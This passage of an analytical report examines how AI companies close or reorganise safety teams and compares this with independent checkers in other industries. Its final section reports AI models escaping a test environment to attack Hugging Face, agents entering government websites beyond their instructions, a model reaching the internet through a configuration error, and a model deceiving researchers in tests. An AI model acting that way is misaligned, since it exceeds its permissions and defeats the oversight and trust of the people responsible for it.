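| OpenAI Preparedness | 2023 | Testing for catastrophic risks | Yes, if tests delayed a model | In dispute since August 2026 | Denies that it disbanded the team |
| OpenAI head of ethics (one person) | August 2025 | Ethics of building models and of how people use them | Unclear | Left July 2026, with no direct replacement | Ethics belongs to many teams |
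| OpenAI safety systems | By 2023 | Assessing and reducing risks before release | Yes, through delay | Still running, under a research executive | Safety and research decisions depend on each other |
| Anthropic's safety researchers | 2021 | Making models safe and testing them | Yes, if findings delayed a model | Still running | Safety is part of its founding purpose |
| Google DeepMind AGI safety | By 2018 | Risks from very capable AI | Little in the short term | Nearly doubled from 2023 to August 2024 | None needed |
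| Meta central integrity | By 2020 | Scams, hate, fake accounts and other abuse | Yes | Still running | None needed |

### Closures and reorganisations

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team comes closest to a complete closure. *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (Schiffer and Newton, 2023) reported that the team had about 30 members in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft laid off the rest the following March, during company-wide cuts of 10,000 jobs. An executive had told the team that he was under very high pressure to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased the total number of people working on responsible AI. Employees said, however, that the office wrote principles and that Ethics and Society had shown engineers how to apply them.

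Facebook moved its Civic Integrity staff instead of dismissing them. Frances Haugen, a former member who leaked thousands of internal documents, said Facebook had dissolved the team after the 2020 election. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, replied that the company had made it part of a larger team so that its election methods could help with subjects such as health. To choose between these descriptions of the same event, one would need to know how many people still worked on elections a year later and whether anyone still represented them at senior meetings.

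Meta's Responsible AI team was also broken up in 2023, and most of its members joined the group building generative AI products. 波波夫 (2026), in *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了*, a commentary from the Chinese company Tencent's research institute, argues that ethics review at Meta then became a rubber stamp, and that this drove out Chloé Bakalar, its chief ethicist. But Bakalar stayed until August 2025, nearly two years later, so the break-up can hardly have been the immediate cause. 波波夫 also describes Bakalar's earlier work at Meta on checklists that product managers had to complete before an algorithm went live. Meta has never published these checklists, so outsiders can't check whether the reviews became weaker.

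Bakalar then became OpenAI's head of ethics and left within a year. Financial Times reporters روزنر-الدين and كريدل (2026), in *«الأخلاق» تقدم استقالتها من «أوبن إيه آي»*, the Arabic version of their article, cited a source who called Bakalar the company's only dedicated ethicist and said it had no replacement so far. Ramesh (2026), in *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure*, gives a stronger version of the same report, saying that OpenAI has no plans to replace Bakalar directly. OpenAI said that ethics isn't the job of one person or team and that several research teams build it into their models. Bakalar had told a conference much the same, adding that no AI company should rely on one person as its moral centre. But the two-task model suggests that when ethics is everyone's job, people will tend to work on something else if their pay or promotion doesn't depend on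 it.

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team probably had little power. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company moved all seven members to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". OpenAI had called the team "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission", according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. If that description was accurate, disbanding the team removed no check on ChatGPT.

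The dispute over the Preparedness team matters more, because that team tested whether models could help cause a catastrophe. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report without asking OpenAI for comment, then added the company's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said its leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody disputes that arrangement, and it appears that no one lost their job. The disagreement is over whether specialists in different teams who report to the same person still count as a team.

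A company can weaken a safety team without dismissing anyone by moving its staff into product units. If Acme spreads 20 safety staff across four product units and they spend half their time on other work, it can truthfully say it still employs 20 people in safety, but they do the safety work of ten. If the 20 keep their duties and see new versions of the products earlier, the same move could make them more effective. An announcement that staff have moved doesn't show which of these has happened.

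OpenAI made a larger change of this kind in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that its safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, in a new post covering both research and safety. *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's reporting, quotes the company's argument that good safety decisions require an understanding of what models can do, and that good research decisions require an understanding of the risks. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o supports this argument, because the flattery arose in training and safety staff who worked closely with the training might have caught it sooner. However, one executive now has to weigh faster research against safety before the disagreement reaches anyone more senior. This is still better for the safety staff than reporting to someone with a target for daily users.

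### Teams that lasted

A team that carries on as before rarely makes the news. Suppose the industry has 100 safety teams and closes ten of them in a year. If reporters write about eight of the closures and four of the 90 surviving teams, two-thirds of the teams in their articles have closed, compared with 10% of all teams. This bias is worse for teams that a company launched with publicity, as OpenAI did with Superalignment, because reporters already know the team's name and what the company promised.

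Reporters also miss some closures. Outsiders learned about Meta's China team only from leaked documents. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had left as head of Preparedness weeks before he announced it on LinkedIn, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. So there may have been more closures than are publicly known, even though the proportion of known teams that closed is too high an estimate for all teams.

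Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team is one of the few to publish its own growth. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), who help lead it, wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that it grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% by August 2024, so it nearly doubled overall. The team mostly studies risks from future systems, so its growth doesn't show how Google treats staff who want to change a profitable product today.

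Meta has a large integrity staff working on profitable products. In 2021, Meta said that 40,000 people worked on safety and security, up from about 10,000 in 2017. Many were contractors who reviewed posts. But a safety organisation can grow for years and still be overruled when a proposal becomes expensive. Meta, for example, later set a revenue guardrail for the team vetting its advertisers.

Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. For *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) interviewed three former employees and two people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 employees. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision and wanted companies to compete on safety. Both could be right, because a company's safety staff can grow in number while shrinking as a share of its employees.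 If half of a company's first 100 employees work on safety and a tenth of its 5,000 do later, the safety staff have grown from 50 to 500.

### Conflicts over computing power and speed

OpenAI's Superalignment team studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, so its dispute with the company wasn't about harm to ChatGPT's users. When the team launched, OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything like that and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who led the team with the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, said on leaving that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

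That conflict between safety and commercial goals is different from Acme's. The processors Superalignment used were unavailable for training or running products, but it couldn't have made ChatGPT less profitable by publishing a paper. Any long-term research project takes processors away from products in this way, even one unrelated to safety.

Of OpenAI's Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and safety systems teams, only the safety systems team is still running. This suggests that companies don't close safety teams mainly because they cost revenue, since the safety systems team assesses models before release and can delay them, which should have put it in more danger than the others. Perhaps OpenAI kept it because it needs those assessments to satisfy regulators and business customers, whereas it can sell ChatGPT without a team that explains the mission. A safety team may be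 more likely to survive when the company can't release its product without the team's work, even if the team causes more arguments.

OpenAI's Model Behavior team is a closer match for Acme's conflict. About four months after the team objected to the sycophantic update, OpenAI moved the roughly 14 members into the group that refines models after their initial training. TechCrunch reported that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff it was time to bring the team's work closer to core model development. No public evidence suggests the move was retaliation. It could have been a way to quiet a troublesome team, but it would also have been a sensible response to an update that went wrong in training.

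### What happened to the harm afterwards

The most data come from Twitter. After Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 and later renamed it X, the company told Australia's online safety regulator how many safety staff it had lost. By May 2023, the total had fallen by 30%, from 4,062 to 2,849. That total hides the deepest cut, which was among the safety engineers who built the tools the other staff used. Their number fell by 80%, from 279 to 55. X also took 20% longer to respond to reports of hateful posts and 75% longer to respond to reports of hateful direct messages.

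*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) measured hate speech on the platform from January 2022 to June 2023. The weekly rate was about 50% higher after Musk bought the platform than in the months before, and likes on hateful posts doubled. The study also found no fall in activity by fake accounts, which Musk had promised to remove. But the rise in hate speech began just before the purchase, so the layoffs can't have started it. Musk also restored many banned accounts and changed the rules, and his arrival may have attracted different users. The researchers could not attribute the increase to any one policy.

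The cuts don't seem to have made X richer, either. Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Advertisers disliked much of what Musk did and said, so only part of that loss can be due to weaker moderation. Even so, X was short of cash when it cut safety staff who were probably protecting its revenue.

A few months after reorganising its Model Behavior team, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which did far better than GPT-4o on the test with a simulated delusional user. This doesn't prove the reorganisation helped, since the company was under heavy public pressure by then, but it is evidence against the assumption that a team's work stops when the team loses its name. The reported break-up of the Preparedness team didn't cause OpenAI's models to break out of a test environment and attack the company Hugging Face, because the attack happened weeks earlier.

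For several other teams, nobody can measure the harm caused by disbanding them. Superalignment worked on systems that didn't exist yet. Haugen linked the end of Civic Integrity to the attack on the US Capitol five weeks later, but a disputed election would have filled Facebook with angry posts even if the company had kept the team. Meta's disbanding of its China team remains the best natural experiment.

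### What safety staff have told researchers

Interviews can show what happens inside a team before a company closes it. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews with people responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies. It describes three beliefs that shaped their work: that clever engineers can work out ethics for themselves, that a technical tool can fix most ethical problems, and that a company can do only as much good as the market will reward. The third belief makes it hard to get a proposal like advertiser verification approved, however well its supporters document the harm.

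For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Interviewees commonly described employers that acted only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity or a coming law. Companies seldom rewarded responsible AI work in performance reviews, and some people did it on top of their official jobs. The practitioners wanted employers to look for harms early and to give named people responsibility for them.

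*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. The interviewees faced three main obstacles: their colleagues cared most about launching products, ethics was hard to express in the numbers that determined company goals, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising a concern was therefore a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

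Software workers without "ethics" in their job title face these difficulties too. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software workers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21. Many could identify a problem but couldn't get it fixed, because they needed to keep their jobs or because their employer had reasons to carry on. Training them to recognise harm would do little to help.

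Interviews in Hill and Valentino-DeVries's 2025 investigation of OpenAI and Nolan's 2026 article on Anthropic describe similar strains at AI companies. The UK government research was a little more encouraging because it found that companies were involving safety staff earlier.

These samples cannot show how common the problems are, because people with a grievance may be keener to talk and people who fear for their jobs may refuse. The researchers also did not interview a comparison group from a department such as accounting or customer support, where staff might also complain about reorganisations and managers who care only about launches. But the studies took place at different companies over several years and describe similar obstacles, so the obstacles are unlikely to be specific to one bad employer.

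### How safety staff lose influence

A team that cannot stop a release has to persuade someone who can. Five Meta teams backed private accounts for teenagers in 2020, but their agreement was not binding, and the growth team's opposition was enough to prevent the launch. OpenAI's Model Behavior team was in a similar position with the sycophantic update.

Safety staff also have to prove harm in the growth team's terms, which favour effects that show up within a week. They can try to get round this by arguing that a safety measure will keep users or please advertisers. That can work for measures against scams and spam, but hardly for measures against flattery, which users enjoy. This argument also teaches managers to expect a commercial reason for every safety measure.

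Personal ties can make up for a lack of authority, but only until people change jobs. Suppose an Acme safety researcher needs the support of four product managers, and a quarter of managers change jobs every six months. Each manager has a 56% chance of still being in the job after a year. If they move independently, the chance that all four are still there is only 10%. The researcher has to explain the problem again to any replacements, who never saw the original evidence. A written rule that complaints can block a launch would survive those moves much better.

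Turnover among leaders causes the same difficulty. In less than two years, leadership of OpenAI's safety systems team passed from Lilian Weng to Johannes Heidecke and then to Jain, who began as interim head. Aleksander Madry stopped leading Preparedness in 2024, and Candela, who took over that July, had moved to a healthcare team by the following spring. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to let behaviour problems block a launch. By July 2026, Model Behavior was no longer a separate team and Heidecke was leaving. The promise may well still hold, but fewer of the people who remember why OpenAI made it are in a position to insist on it.

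Departing staff can use their knowledge at another company. Leike went to Anthropic to continue his work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's work on how ChatGPT responds to emotional reliance and mental health crises, later joined Anthropic's alignment team. Each move weakened OpenAI's safety staff but kept that person's expertise in the industry.

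### The resignations of 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week of February 2026 and warned the public about AI. Zoë Hitzig's resignation from OpenAI that month comes closest to the conflict between revenue and harm, because Hitzig was protesting advertising in ChatGPT. Hitzig warned about what ads would tempt the company to do later, but did not say that managers had already overruled a safety team to protect ad revenue.

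The resignation that drew the most attention, Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic in September, was about a different issue. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, the post had 159 million views. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, so his post wasn't a safety team member's account of a lost argument. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, also mentions a safety researcher who was distressed by the pace of AI progress and left the company in February to study poetry.

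Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Coxon resigned but Hubinger stayed, so resignations are a poor measure of how many employees are worried.

Leaders' departures are even harder to interpret. 金融界's summary lists eight people who left senior safety roles at OpenAI between 2024 and 2026. Of the eight, only Leike publicly accused the company of putting products ahead of safety. Miles Brundage, the adviser on AGI readiness, wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for what was coming. Sutskever and Weng praised OpenAI's progress. Achiam said he had no single reason for leaving. Vallone and Heidecke made no public criticism, and Madry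 had switched to research on reasoning before he left.

A former employee's silence is only weak evidence that they left happily. Vox revealed in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice that month, but former employees may still stay quiet because they own shares, want a reference or dislike public arguments. Bakalar declined to comment on leaving, so commentators who attribute the departure to commercial pressure are guessing.

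Someone who gives up a well-paid job over a concern is probably sincere, but may still be wrong. Few employees resign, though even if only 5% of Anthropic's 5,000 employees left in a year, that would be 250 people, most of whom the public would never hear about. Resignations are most useful when the person describes a specific proposal, who rejected it and why, because reporters or a court can then look for the documents.

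Safety concerns can still affect a company's decisions after a run of departures. In August 2026, soon after Heidecke, Achiam and Bakalar had left, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its Astra model to strengthen its internal security. It did so after the Hugging Face attack and under government pressure, so the decision isn't evidence that its safety staff had much influence.

### What a survival rate would require

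Seven of the 13 teams in the table no longer exist as separate teams, and Preparedness might be an eighth. Most of the seven are in the table because their closure made the news, so we can't infer from it what share of safety teams close. Only Microsoft's team ended with the dismissal of everyone left in it. Even well-known safety teams can lose their independence quickly. Superalignment lasted ten months and Mission Alignment less than a year and a half.

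Averages of only the closed teams are also misleading. Suppose three teams close after one, two and three years, while two others are still running after five. The closed teams lasted two years on average, but all five have already averaged 3.2 years, and that average will rise as the surviving teams continue. A sound estimate has to include the surviving teams and account for not yet knowing how long they will last.

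Researchers would also need to compare safety teams with teams that have nothing to do with safety. Companies as young as OpenAI reorganise often, and a product team might last no longer than Mission Alignment did. If 10% of ordinary teams and 20% of safety teams closed each year, researchers would need to follow about 200 of each for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference. No single AI company is likely to have 200 safety teams, so researchers would have to combine data from several companies or several years.

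For each team, the companies would have to disclose when it started, its size, whom it reported to, whether it could block a launch and where its members went. X's answers to the Australian regulator show that a company can produce at least the staff numbers when it has to. Records of objections would be even more useful, because a team can last ten years by never objecting to anything expensive. Researchers would want to know how often each team asked for a change, what the change would have cost, and whether the company made it.

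## Evidence from other industries on making checkers independent

Factories, banks and aircraft makers have long hired or paid the people who check them. In a few cases, researchers have measured the effects of changing this arrangement. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on industrial pollution in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an Indian state, introduced yearly audits of highly polluting plants by outside firms. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Under the rules, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly at a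 typical textile plant. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half for a package of four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
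2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

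Near the end of the trial, the engineers also re-checked plants under the old system, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports. Under the old one, auditors found only 7% of plants over the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found 59% over. The auditors reported nearly three-quarters of plants as just below the limit, probably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a very low reading.

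Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants that hadn't chosen them. Because these were the same firms, the difference can't simply be due to more honest firms joining the trial. It also fits the earlier prediction about independent checkers.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The 0.21 estimate is also less reliable than the one for false reports, because a few extreme readings at old-system plants contribute to it. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduced the difference to 0.11 standard deviations.

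The way the regulator penalised plants explains why only the dirtiest ones cleaned up. When it acted on readings more than ten times the limit, it cut off the plant's power or threatened closure more than 70% of the time. When it acted on readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. An accurate report seems to have changed a plant's behaviour only if the plant expected a serious penalty.

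### Which changes could have done the work

Every plant under the new system got all of the changes, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Higher pay alone is unlikely to have been enough. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more than under the old system, but taking proper measurements cost them an estimated 26,000 more. An auditor interested only in money could have kept the extra fee and continued to invent readings.

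Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. Reported pollution at new-system plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But the researchers also reassigned auditors that year and showed them how accurate their earlier readings had been, and either step could have contributed. The re-checks probably helped too. Once engineers began visiting old-system plants, auditors reported more accurately at those plants if their clients had recently had a visit.

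Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Re-checks are less effective if a plant can still reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract, and random assignment helps little if the fee doesn't cover the work. An AI company that hires its own outside evaluator and calls the evaluation independent has adopted none of the four changes. Who selects and pays the checker also matters for Meta's court-ordered auditor.

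The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period plants might have learned to bribe the engineers as well.

### Using the same design for chatbots and ads

Re-checks might work even better for a chatbot than for a factory, because a second laboratory can test the same version. Suppose a regulator assigns Acme an evaluator, who runs 1,000 conversations and reports that the chatbot wrongly took the user's side in 20% of them. An honest second laboratory should usually get within about four points of that. If it gets 35%, the first evaluator was careless or lenient, or Acme supplied a different version.

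The result would still have less force than a pollution reading, because nobody has set a limit for flattery comparable to Gujarat's legal limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre. Acme could accept the 35% figure as accurate but argue that it is harmless. The Gujarat trial gives no reason to expect Acme to change the chatbot unless a bad score brings a penalty or loses it customers.

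Scam ads are easier to audit. If 4% of the ads Meta shows were scams, an auditor could estimate that share to within about 0.4 percentage points from a random sample of 10,000 ad views. The definition of a scam would affect the result much more than sampling error. If Meta's rules covered only 23% of scams, as they did on the Singapore police's list, an auditor who applied those rules would report a share of about 0.9%.

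Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and all took the same kinds of measurements. An evaluator of AI models may need months to learn one company's systems, so a regulator might have to assign evaluators for several years at a time, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial auditors.

### Banks with powerful risk officers

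A chief risk officer at a bank has a similar job to a head of safety. Traders earn bonuses from bets that usually pay off, and the risk officer is supposed to stop the ones that could ruin the bank. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured how much power these officers had at 72 large American banks from 1994 to 2009. They built an index from six facts about each bank:

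- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the committee overseeing risk had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

The score combines the six measures using principal component analysis, which gives the most weight to measures that tend to rise and fall together. A bank with a junior, modestly paid risk officer would therefore score low even though it had one. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a risk officer, so having one can't explain which banks did badly in the financial crisis.

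The main measure of risk was the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% across the whole sample. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had falls about 11% smaller in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, the estimated reduction was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method. That is a modest benefit, since it would turn a fall of 4.7% into one of between 4.4% and 4.1%.

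Even this benefit may not come from the risk officers. A cautious bank might both make safe loans and promote its risk officer, in which case it would have done well without one. Some of Ellul and Yerramilli's results fit that explanation. The banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk controls over the next decade and didn't strengthen them more than other banks did.

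To deal with this, the researchers based the 13% estimate on comparisons of each bank with itself in different years. This removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, but not that of a new chief executive who cuts risk and promotes the risk officer at the same time. Further tests suggested that such changes couldn't explain the whole result, but the researchers acknowledged that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

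The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a better test. It required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied. They also compared banks on either side of the size threshold.

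CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) summarises 120 versions of the analysis that the same researchers ran later. Risk fell significantly in 3% of them, rose significantly in 14% and showed no clear change in the rest. Chance alone could easily produce the 3%. The 14% is only weak evidence that the new posts made banks riskier, because the versions reuse much of the same data. The 2019 study had only 94 banks, so it could have missed a reduction as small as 5%.

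*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, by Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, likewise found no fall in risk at banks legally required to set up a committee. Banks that had already chosen to have one had lower risk, especially if the members knew more about the subject. In interviews, the researchers learned that the committees actively questioned managers' proposals, but that tasks required by regulators limited this work.

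Perhaps careful banks choose strong risk oversight, or perhaps Dodd-Frank created posts without giving them enough power, since it didn't require a risk officer to be well paid or able to veto a trade. In either case, a rule that only required Acme to appoint a head of safety or a board safety committee would probably achieve little. Acme's head of safety would also have less evidence to work with than a bank's risk officer, because bad loans eventually show up as losses in the bank's accounts, while most of the harm from a flattering chatbot never appears in the company's.

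### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer of the bank Wells Fargo, was worried about its sales targets four years before they became a national scandal. Some branch employees were meeting the targets by opening accounts that customers hadn't authorised. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four of the bank's directors oversaw, draws on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents.

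Staff called the targets "50/50 plans" because managers expected only half the regions to meet them. The bank also had a rough measure of the damage in the share of new accounts where customers deposited more than a trivial sum, which fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012.

The risk officer for the branches reported to Carrie Tolstedt, who ran them. Loughlin was responsible for risk across the company but couldn't order Tolstedt to change anything. In 2012, he asked whether the targets led to poor-quality sales. The executive who helped set the targets replied that this was a "balancing act", and quoted the investor Charlie Munger's view that "high goals increase the percentage of cheating". When a regional manager took her concerns to Loughlin, Tolstedt told her to stop talking to him.

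More authority, even a veto, might not have been enough, because Loughlin would still have had to be worried enough to use it. He learned in April 2014 that the bank had dismissed about 1,000 people over sales practices the year before. But by early 2015 he thought managers had made good progress, and he advised against cutting their pay. That February, a report to the board lowered the risk rating from high to medium. In May, the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank.

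The board also had poor information. In May 2015, its risk committee asked for the total number of dismissals in the branch business and was told 230. The true number for 2014 alone was 1,327.

Wells Fargo later abolished the sales targets and moved thousands of risk staff out of the business units, 4,100 of them in 2016. But the share of accounts with money in them had begun to recover in 2013, when the bank slowed the growth of its targets and a newspaper exposed the practices, and it was above 95% by 2016. Much of the recovery therefore came before the reorganisation, which suggests that outside attention and easier targets did more than new reporting lines. The measure is imperfect because an employee could raise it by moving a customer's money into an unwanted account.

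The Wells Fargo directors who oversaw the investigation had an interest in its findings. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) called the investigation only nominally independent, noting that the shareholder adviser ISS had recommended votes against all four of the directors in charge. The directors' report does criticise the board, but it blames Tolstedt and the company's decentralised structure much more. The new chief executive, Tim Sloan, accepted the findings in a 2017 statement, but his acceptance adds little support because the report had described his own involvement as limited.

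Of the cases from other industries, this one is the most similar to a platform or chatbot company, where a target for daily users can play the same role as a target for new accounts. The main difference is that an unauthorised account is clearly wrong once someone finds it, whereas managers can disagree in good faith about whether a returning user is satisfied or dependent.

### Boeing employees who certify Boeing aircraft

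Boeing's internal checkers had more formal power than Loughlin. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, because they know the aircraft well and the agency can't check everything itself, but Boeing still pays them. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the House transportation committee investigated how the aircraft had been approved.

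The committee's final report, published in 2020, describes a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Among respondents who did this work, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the FAA's requirements light. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. Drawing attention to MCAS, new software that could push the nose down, made that requirement more likely. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. The committee found that several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this and didn't tell the agency.

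The survey doesn't show how often pressure led someone to approve an unsafe design, and there is no comparable figure for other manufacturers. FAA engineers might also have missed the danger. But the case shows that an official duty to a regulator may not protect people whose careers depend on the company. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the people manufacturers select for this work and by penalising managers who interfere with them, but the manufacturers still pay these people.

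Safety testers at AI companies are generally in a weaker position than those who check aircraft designs, because no regulator has delegated its authority to them. Aviation also has detailed design standards, and investigators publish the causes of major crashes. A tester who thinks a chatbot is too flattering has much less to cite when a product manager disagrees.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

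Governments can also pay employees to report what internal checkers miss or conceal. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets.

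Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards are more often available in health care because the government pays many of the bills. The difference may be partly due to something else about health care, such as billing records that make fraud easier to prove. The study includes only frauds that somebody discovered, so it can't show what share stayed hidden.

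Even so, 82% of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public said their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their responsibilities.

Later research accounts better for the differences between industries. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied appeal court rulings that strengthened whistleblowers' financial incentives in some parts of the United States. Whistleblowers there filed more cases, and a larger share of cases settled, which is evidence against the concern that rewards mostly attract weak claims.

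Dodd-Frank created a similar scheme at the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million. Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies already exposed under state laws. They estimated that the scheme made accounting fraud 12% to 22% less likely.

These results should carry over fairly well to inflated user counts. If Acme deceived investors about its fake accounts and paid a $50 million penalty, the employee who reported it could receive $5 million to $15 million. Rewards could also bring out evidence about scam ads if a company had misled investors about the revenue from them. Rewards would do much less about flattery. An engineer might have proof that Acme knowingly released a flattering chatbot, but the SEC would have no penalty to share unless Acme had also broken securities law, for example by lying to investors about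 it.

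## Safeguards companies have set for themselves

In August 2026, OpenAI stopped part of its own training for two weeks because it judged its safeguards too weak, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its models had broken into Hugging Face, and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. The pause applied to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models that OpenAI planned to release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

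OpenAI wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it hasn't given a figure for the cost. Its new monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Customers didn't wait long for Astra, however, because the large run was for later versions. OpenAI released the first version on 3 September, as it announced in *Safety overview* (2026).

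A second pause followed later that month. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents sometimes exceeded their instructions, for instance by getting into government websites. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) linked the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI resumed training in October.

During the second pause, OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, wrote that the launch had been due in October and that the model had tried to deceive researchers in tests. The articles differ on whether OpenAI delayed or cancelled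 the model. Either way, safety concerns stopped a commercial release, which outsiders rarely get to see. OpenAI gave up less by holding the model back than it might have, because it had launched three others that month.

Anthropic also paused some training for several weeks, after its own models took unauthorised actions in security tests. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Because both companies paused around the same time, neither fell as far behind its rival as Acme would if it dropped a feature that Bolt kept. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions.

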